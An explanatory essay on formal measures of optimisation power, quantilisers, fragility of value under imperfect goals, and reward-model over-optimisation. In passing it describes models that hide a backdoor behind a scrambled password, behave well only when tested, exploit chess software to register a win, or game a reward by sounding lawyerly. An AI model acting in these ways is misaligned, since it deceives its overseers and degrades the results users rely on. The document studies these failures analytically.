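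Some researchers already prove weak guarantees about deep learning and try to strengthen them. Kosoy wants to start with strong guarantees for algorithms that are too slow to use, then make the algorithms faster until the two approaches meet. Her plan includes a version of the consensus algorithm, and she expects it to involve some trade-off between safety and capability. She would use the first such AI only to help design its successor.

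Experiments on trained models have already provided evidence on the question without an agreed definition. For example, researchers found that the language model GPT-OSS-20B picked up useless keys in mazes, which suggests that it had learned an unintended association. But finding bad behaviour shows only that it exists, and little can be concluded about untested situations when none is found. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.03% of similar situations, but not if the model can tell a test from real use.

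*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) combines theory with experiment. It uses algorithmic information theory to show how one principle for restraining reinforcement learning agents can fail. Current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but the researchers fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. They suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with the stricter "don't do anything I mightn't do".

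A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to the ARC puzzles) describes a plan closer to Demski's aim. ARC hopes to monitor training, detect each new structure as it appears in the model, and use what it finds to improve an estimate of how the model will behave. The estimate would come from the model's mechanism and a description of its likely inputs.

Researchers can therefore learn something useful before they have formal models, but guarantees do require such models first, since a theorem needs a definition. The prospectus did not settle on a definition, and Demski admitted that he had only gestured "at a cloud of possible formal versions". A commenter saw this as an advantage. Discussions of terms such as "goal-directedness" often stall because everyone has a different concept in mind, so the commenter advised researchers to choose one version and see what follows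 from it.

### Computational hardness as an alternative

The engineer Keith Adams would start from a different concept, the hardness of problems. His 2025 essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that no mathematical concept corresponds to intelligence, so nobody can prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. Computational complexity theory, by contrast, has a precise notion of a hard problem, which applies to every possible program, however clever.

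One of Adams's examples is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and nobody knows a method that stays efficient as the list grows. Other examples are packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, and finding values that make a logical formula true. An efficient method for any of these three problems would give one for the others. Nearly all experts believe no such method exists, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Adams suggests using hard problems as barriers around AI, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

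The first part of the argument is overstated. Legg and Hutter's definition is mathematical, and Leike and Hutter proved theorems about its limits. Adams is right that researchers have not agreed on a definition and cannot compute the main ones exactly, but they can prove theorems about a definition without computing it exactly.

Hardness also limits AI less than the essay suggests. It describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows, but many cases are easy, and a nearly optimal route is often good enough. An AI could be dangerous without solving any hard problem exactly, just as people can be. Adams does not claim to have worked out how hardness would make AI safe.

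Hard problems can also obstruct developers. A model might misbehave only when given a secret password, and store only a scrambled version of that password, which is easy to check an input against but practically impossible to reverse. Developers who could read every part of the model still couldn't find the password and trigger the behaviour in a test.

Researchers can apply complexity theory directly to alignment. In one game-theoretic model, even fully rational agents with unlimited computing power need time proportional to the number of possible tasks to become aligned with high probability. If 40 yes-or-no features describe a task, there are about a trillion possible tasks. A matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general. But such a result requires a definition of alignment first, because hardness is defined only for precisely stated problems.

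## Optimisation power applied to value-neutral training and imperfect goals

Two proposals use a measure of optimisation to make a definite claim about alignment. The first concerns whether a training method serves some goals better than others, and the second what happens when a system optimises ever harder for a goal that is almost right.

### Optimisation power for a whole model

Yudkowsky's formula scores a single outcome, but a trained model produces many outcomes, some better than others. In 2020 Hubinger extended the formula to whole models by comparing them with *quantilisers*. A quantiliser ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by a utility function, then picks one at random from the top fraction q (the best 10% if q = 0.1). Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to agents that always take the best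 action. The abstract of Taylor's paper, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

To score a model M, one finds the quantiliser that does as well as M on average and takes:

opt(M) = −log₂ q

Suppose the utilities of the baseline actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A quantiliser then averages 100 − 50q. A model that averages 95 matches a quantiliser with q = 0.1, so it scores 3.3 bits. A model that averages 99.5 matches q = 0.01 and scores 6.6 bits.

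Hubinger defined q as the smallest fraction whose quantiliser is at least as good as the model. But a quantiliser with a smaller fraction never does worse, so under that wording q could shrink towards zero for any model. The definition works if q is the largest such fraction. It also needs goals that distinguish between good actions. If half of all actions achieve a goal perfectly, no model can score more than 1 bit on that goal. Hubinger would exclude such goals by requiring that a more selective quantiliser always do strictly better.

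### Does training favour some goals over others?

Hubinger wanted this measure so he could define a property called compatibility with strategy-stealing. The term, in which "stealing" a strategy means copying it, comes from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain similar influence.

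Hubinger applies the idea to a single training method, which produces a model that pursues whatever goal people choose. The method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of the models' optimisation power is small across the goals people might choose. Suppose a company can train a model to raise profits, to cut delivery times or to improve its customers' lives. If the three models each score 10 bits for their own goals, the standard deviation is zero. If they score 10, 9 and 2 bits, it is about 3.6, and the method strongly favours the first two goals.

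Such a method could do harm even if every model tries to do exactly what its user asks. Training depends on feedback, which is easy to get on profits but hard to get on whether the world is in a good state. Hubinger imagines an AI aligned with Google's chief executive, who wants the company to make money but also wants other people to be happy. If the AI is much better at making money than at making people happy, the chief executive may choose to give it more and more resources for making money, or be forced to by competitors. Most of the resources then go to the values that are easy to measure.

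In an earlier post, *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger used the standard deviation, across goals, of the utility an optimiser adds compared with doing nothing, which requires a common unit of utility. A commenter noted that any optimiser would look biased if the goals included making paperclips and making perpetual motion machines, since perpetual motion is impossible. The 2020 version compares percentiles, so it needs no common unit, and its condition on goals excludes perpetual motion because no action does better at it than any other.

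The scores still depend on the baseline, and Hubinger suggested using a universal prior over policies. As in Kosoy's measure, the score is then roughly the length of the simplest policy that does as well, and Kosoy suggested subtracting the goal's complexity here too. Suppose a 500-bit planning program works equally well for any goal written into it. The policy takes 600 bits with a 100-bit goal and 800 bits with a 300-bit goal, so the scores differ by 200 bits although the planner is equally good at both. Subtracting the goal's complexity gives 500 bits in both cases. Hubinger agreed with the correction. Another commenter was less sure, because a program with one goal written into it does not yet work for other goals, even if changing the goal would be easy.

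A more practical difficulty is that calculating the score for a goal requires ranking outcomes by how well they achieve it. People cannot do this reliably for hard-to-measure values, which are the ones the test is meant to protect. A deceptive model might also appear neutral only during testing. When a commenter raised this objection to the earlier measure, Hubinger replied that the test concerns the model's internal algorithm, not its output, but accepted that such deception was still possible.

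Even a perfectly neutral method would not ensure a good future. In the discussion of Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans for the long term without this limit. Christiano answered that the AI should follow the preferences people would have on reflection, such as wanting to keep control of their resources. But he agreed that people might misuse AI because they do not understand or care about the long term.

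### When a nearly correct goal becomes harmful

A training method could work equally well for every goal and still give a model a slightly wrong one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies this case, in which researchers train an agent until its value function passes a test of similarity to the human one, then deploy it with optimising power k. As k grows, the agent shifts probability towards the states it values most, and the expected value under its own value function never falls.

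One optimiser that fits this description multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × value) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The paper applies its theory to a railway junction where an agent sets two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of 1% and the other settings with 33% each. The table shows the expected human value as k grows.

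| Optimising power k | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the correct goal | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agent that is wrong about the crash | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Up to about k = 10, the flawed agent is nearly as useful as the correct one. After that, it becomes worse as it gets more powerful. Someone who tested it only at low power would see steady improvement.

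The paper calls a goal catastrophic if unlimited optimisation of it drives expected human value to its minimum, for any optimiser and any starting distribution in which every state is possible. A goal is partly catastrophic if unlimited optimisation drives expected human value to some level η or below. The theorems give the conditions under which such a goal can pass the researchers' test.

In a finite world, the test guarantees that the agent and humans disagree about at most a share β of all states. Both rate states from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best imaginable outcome. If humans value some states more than others but consider none perfect, a catastrophic goal can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is enough to allow one disagreement. Two switches have four possible settings, so β must be below 1/4 to rule out a catastrophic goal. With 20 switches,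 the agent must agree with humans about all 1,048,576 settings.

The result is milder if some states are perfect. Suppose there are 1,000 states, people consider 99 of them perfect, and human values take at least three different levels. A catastrophic goal can then pass only if β is at least 100/1,000, or 10%. The agent has to be wrong about all 99 perfect states as well as the worst one, because otherwise some optimiser might choose a perfect state.

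This threshold depends on the strict definition. Suppose the agent's only mistake is rating the worst state as perfect. It is then indifferent between 100 states, including the worst one. The optimiser in the railway example, starting from equal probabilities, would end up in the worst state 1% of the time, but another optimiser might go there every time. The definition does not count this goal as catastrophic, because not every optimiser leads to the worst result. *When Is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the same work, acknowledges that many such goals exist for any amount of error. It defends the definition as a generous assumption, equivalent to letting the researchers guide which optimiser the agent uses.

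In a continuous world, a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box, and values change continuously from state to state. The test guarantees that, for states drawn from some smooth distribution, the agent's values and human values differ by more than α with probability less than β. The theorem is that a catastrophic goal can always pass, however small α and β are. The proof adds a thin spike to the human value function at the worst state and slightly trims the other high values, so that the agent values the worst state above all others.

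Testers are unlikely to find a thin enough spike. If it covers a millionth of the distribution, 10,000 random tests will miss it 99% of the time. But a weak optimiser is also unlikely to find it. If the baseline is the same distribution, a quantiliser with 10 bits of optimisation power selects the spike about 0.1% of the time, and one with 20 bits always does. The theorem applies only in the limit as optimisation power goes to infinity, so it does not show that a particular system will reach the spike.

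In the paper's last setting, human value increases with each of several attributes, and training guarantees that the agent's value does too, so the two can differ only in how they trade off the attributes. The set of possible combinations must be bounded. A partly catastrophic goal at level η can then satisfy the training guarantee exactly when people value some efficient combination at η or less, where "efficient" means that no attribute can increase without another decreasing.

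The paper's example is an agent that manages a restaurant and cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. Suppose each runs from 0 to 10, their squares can add up to at most 100, and people value 2 × satisfaction + meals. The best combination is worth 22.4. An agent that doubles the weight on meals instead of satisfaction will choose a combination worth 17.9, a fifth less. Some agents that want more of both will choose 10 meals and no satisfaction, which is worth only 10, but none will choose zero of both. Such an agent could choose the worst possible result only if some combination were better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other than every alternative. The paper considers sets of options with this property possible but unnatural.

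The danger disappears under a stronger guarantee, that the agent's values differ from human values by at most 0.05 in every state. The agent's favourite state is then at most 0.10 worse for people than the best one, however large k becomes. The researchers doubt that anyone could verify this guarantee, because a larger error in even one tiny region would break it.

The theorems also show only that harmful goals exist among those that pass, not how likely training is to produce one. The researchers call the spiked goal unnatural and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. A prior that favours simple goals could in principle give a probability, but that probability could be almost anything, depending on the reference machine. There is some reason to expect learned goals to have fewer gross errors than written ones. A person who describes a face in words may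 forget to mention nostrils, while a network trained on photographs will usually include them. However, producing a typical face is easier than producing the image that the network rates as most face-like, and fragility concerns the second task.

### Limiting the harm with quantilisers

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers. At the railway junction, a quantiliser with the flawed goal and q = 0.34 chooses between the crash and the best setting. It causes a crash 2.9% of the time and achieves an average human value of 0.87. The crash rate rises to 10% at q = 0.1 and 100% at q = 0.01.

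A quantiliser makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's. This guarantee holds however badly someone has specified the goal. Each bit of optimisation power therefore at most doubles the expected harm. If the baseline causes $1 of damage on average, 10 bits can raise this to $1,024 at most. According to a comment on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, the important part of Taylor's work is the matching optimality theorem, which shows that no other method has a better guarantee if all one knows about the true costs is that the baseline's expected cost is bounded.

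The guarantee is useful only if the baseline is fairly safe. *When to Use Quantilization* makes this plausible for a baseline that imitates a teacher, because the teacher may leave some failures out of the reward function but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many connected decisions. Ten daily choices, each from the top 10% of actions, can make a particular harmful sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the baseline.

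### Over-optimised reward models

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Developers of language models face this problem when they train against a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Experiments with reward models can show the effects of limited optimisation, whereas the fragility theorems concern unlimited optimisation.

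The early results come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then optimised against a proxy in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the original one, and found that the gold score followed:

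- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and KL divergence is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. The score returns to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

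Larger proxies and more preference data reduced over-optimisation, and using a larger language model did not increase it. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was also similar. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable models always exploit a flawed goal more, because it covers only two model sizes, and both models are now very old. Gao and colleagues also warned that the trends might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

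*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Developers can slow over-optimisation by retraining the reward model on new feedback, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gains diminish. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar with their formula, in which k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

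How much optimisation a given amount of data can support was less clear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. With M preference comparisons and a KL divergence of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no guaranteed benefit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. That part fitted the results much better than growth in proportion to M or √M, but log M without the square root often fitted almost as well, and it fitted very slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest proxies. The judge was again a large model instead of people,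 and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers without training the language model.

The theory behind this result assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, and its optimal proxy is the best possible estimate given the data. Choosing by such an estimate does no harm on average. The fragility theorems, by contrast, allow any error that passes the test, including a spike in the worst possible place. Real reward models fall between these cases because their errors are neither harmless nor chosen by an adversary.

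### How many bits is the best of 16?

KL divergence and optimisation power are both in bits, but they can give quite different figures for the same selection. For best-of-n sampling with no ties, the KL divergence in nats is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With 16 samples this is 1.84 nats, or about 2.6 bits. The expected value of Yudkowsky's measure, with unselected answers as the baseline, is instead:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / ln 2

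For 16 samples, this is about 4.9 bits. Part of the difference arises because even one random sample has an expected score of 1.4 bits.

| Measure, in bits | 1 sample | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Expected optimisation power (Yudkowsky) | 1.4 | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| Whole-model optimisation power (Hubinger), if rewards are spread evenly | 0 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
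| Largest possible increase in an answer's probability, as a base-2 logarithm | 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

The measure in the last row matters for safety because it limits expected harm, as it does for a quantiliser. The best of 16 samples can cause at most 16 times the baseline's expected harm. Confusing the measures would make a safety limit much looser than intended. A limit of 4.9 bits allows about 16 samples if it refers to expected optimisation power, but about 80 if it refers to KL divergence.

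Within best-of-n sampling, the two measures rise together, and the gap between them settles at about 2.3 bits. Between methods, one can rise without the other. Suppose a model that used to end its answers with one of 1,024 equally likely phrases learns to use the same one every time. Its KL divergence rises by 10 bits even if nobody cares about the phrase. Garrabrant's measure avoids this by counting only the smallest divergence that would achieve an equally good result. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the two. The methods looked more alike when measured by the proxy's score.

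A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose training reward favoured answers that looked lawyerly. Between training steps 15 and 45, the model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If that figure was an average per token, as training software often logs, the total divergence for a 400-token answer could have been nearly 3 nats. By the end of training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger set of questions had fallen by 43 percentage points.

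### Does Goodhart's law require a limit on optimisation?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers need a "principled limit" on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They say that trained models never fully satisfy their training objective, because networks, data and computing time are finite, and that the objective is itself only a proxy for what developers want. They rely on recent theorems showing that optimising a proxy remains useful if very large discrepancies between it and the true goal are rare compared with very good outcomes, but can become useless or harmful if they are more common. They consider the harmful case a "plausible default", because the discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out. They want a limit because nobody can tell in advance where the harm begins.

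The first step is sound, but it establishes only that errors exist, not that they are large. The step from large discrepancies to harm needs a further assumption about where they occur. Suppose half of all candidate models are good (1) and half are bad (0), and the proxy is accurate except for one candidate in a thousand, whose score it inflates by a random and usually enormous amount. If inflation is equally likely for good and bad candidates, then:

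- Selecting the top half, which takes 1 bit, gives an average true value of 0.999.
- Selecting the top thousandth, which takes 10 bits, gives an average of about 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

Strong selection then gives no benefit, but it does no harm compared with no selection. Selection does no harm whenever the error is independent of the true goal, because a better candidate is then at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. If the proxy inflates the scores of only bad candidates, however, selecting the top thousandth gives an average of 0. Optimisation does harm only if large errors tend to occur with bad outcomes.

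Such a connection is plausible in many real cases. Resources spent on meals cannot be spent on customer satisfaction, and a system that cheats to get a high score usually neglects the real task. Maier and colleagues mention reasoning models that, when told to beat a strong chess program, exploited flaws in the software to register a win. But such examples do not show that harm is the default for general-purpose systems. Maier and colleagues also note that the theorems they cite cover only particular families of distributions.

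Another difficulty with their conclusion is that if nobody can tell where harm begins, nobody can tell whether a limit is low enough or whether existing systems have already passed it. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity, but don't say by how much. Both would increase errors of the first kind, since a model with less training or capacity satisfies its objective less well. The results for reward models also show that better proxies and more data can move the turning point, allowing more optimisation before quality falls. Developers can sometimes observe the decline by testing true performance during training, as in the legal model. This would not work for a rare disaster or for a model that behaves well only when tested.

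The argument that over-optimised systems would then escape human control also depends on the instrumental convergence thesis. Maier and colleagues expect strong optimisation to favour systems that resist correction. This applies mainly to agents that plan over long periods, and less clearly to a model that picks the best of 16 answers.

A quantiliser is a better basis for a limit, because developers can set the limit without knowing where the proxy fails. If they can accept expected harm of up to 1,000 times the baseline's, they can allow just under 10 bits of optimisation. They would still need a baseline whose expected harm they could estimate, and would have to count the bits over the whole sequence of actions. For an agent that takes thousands of steps, 10 bits in total leaves very little room to improve on the baseline.
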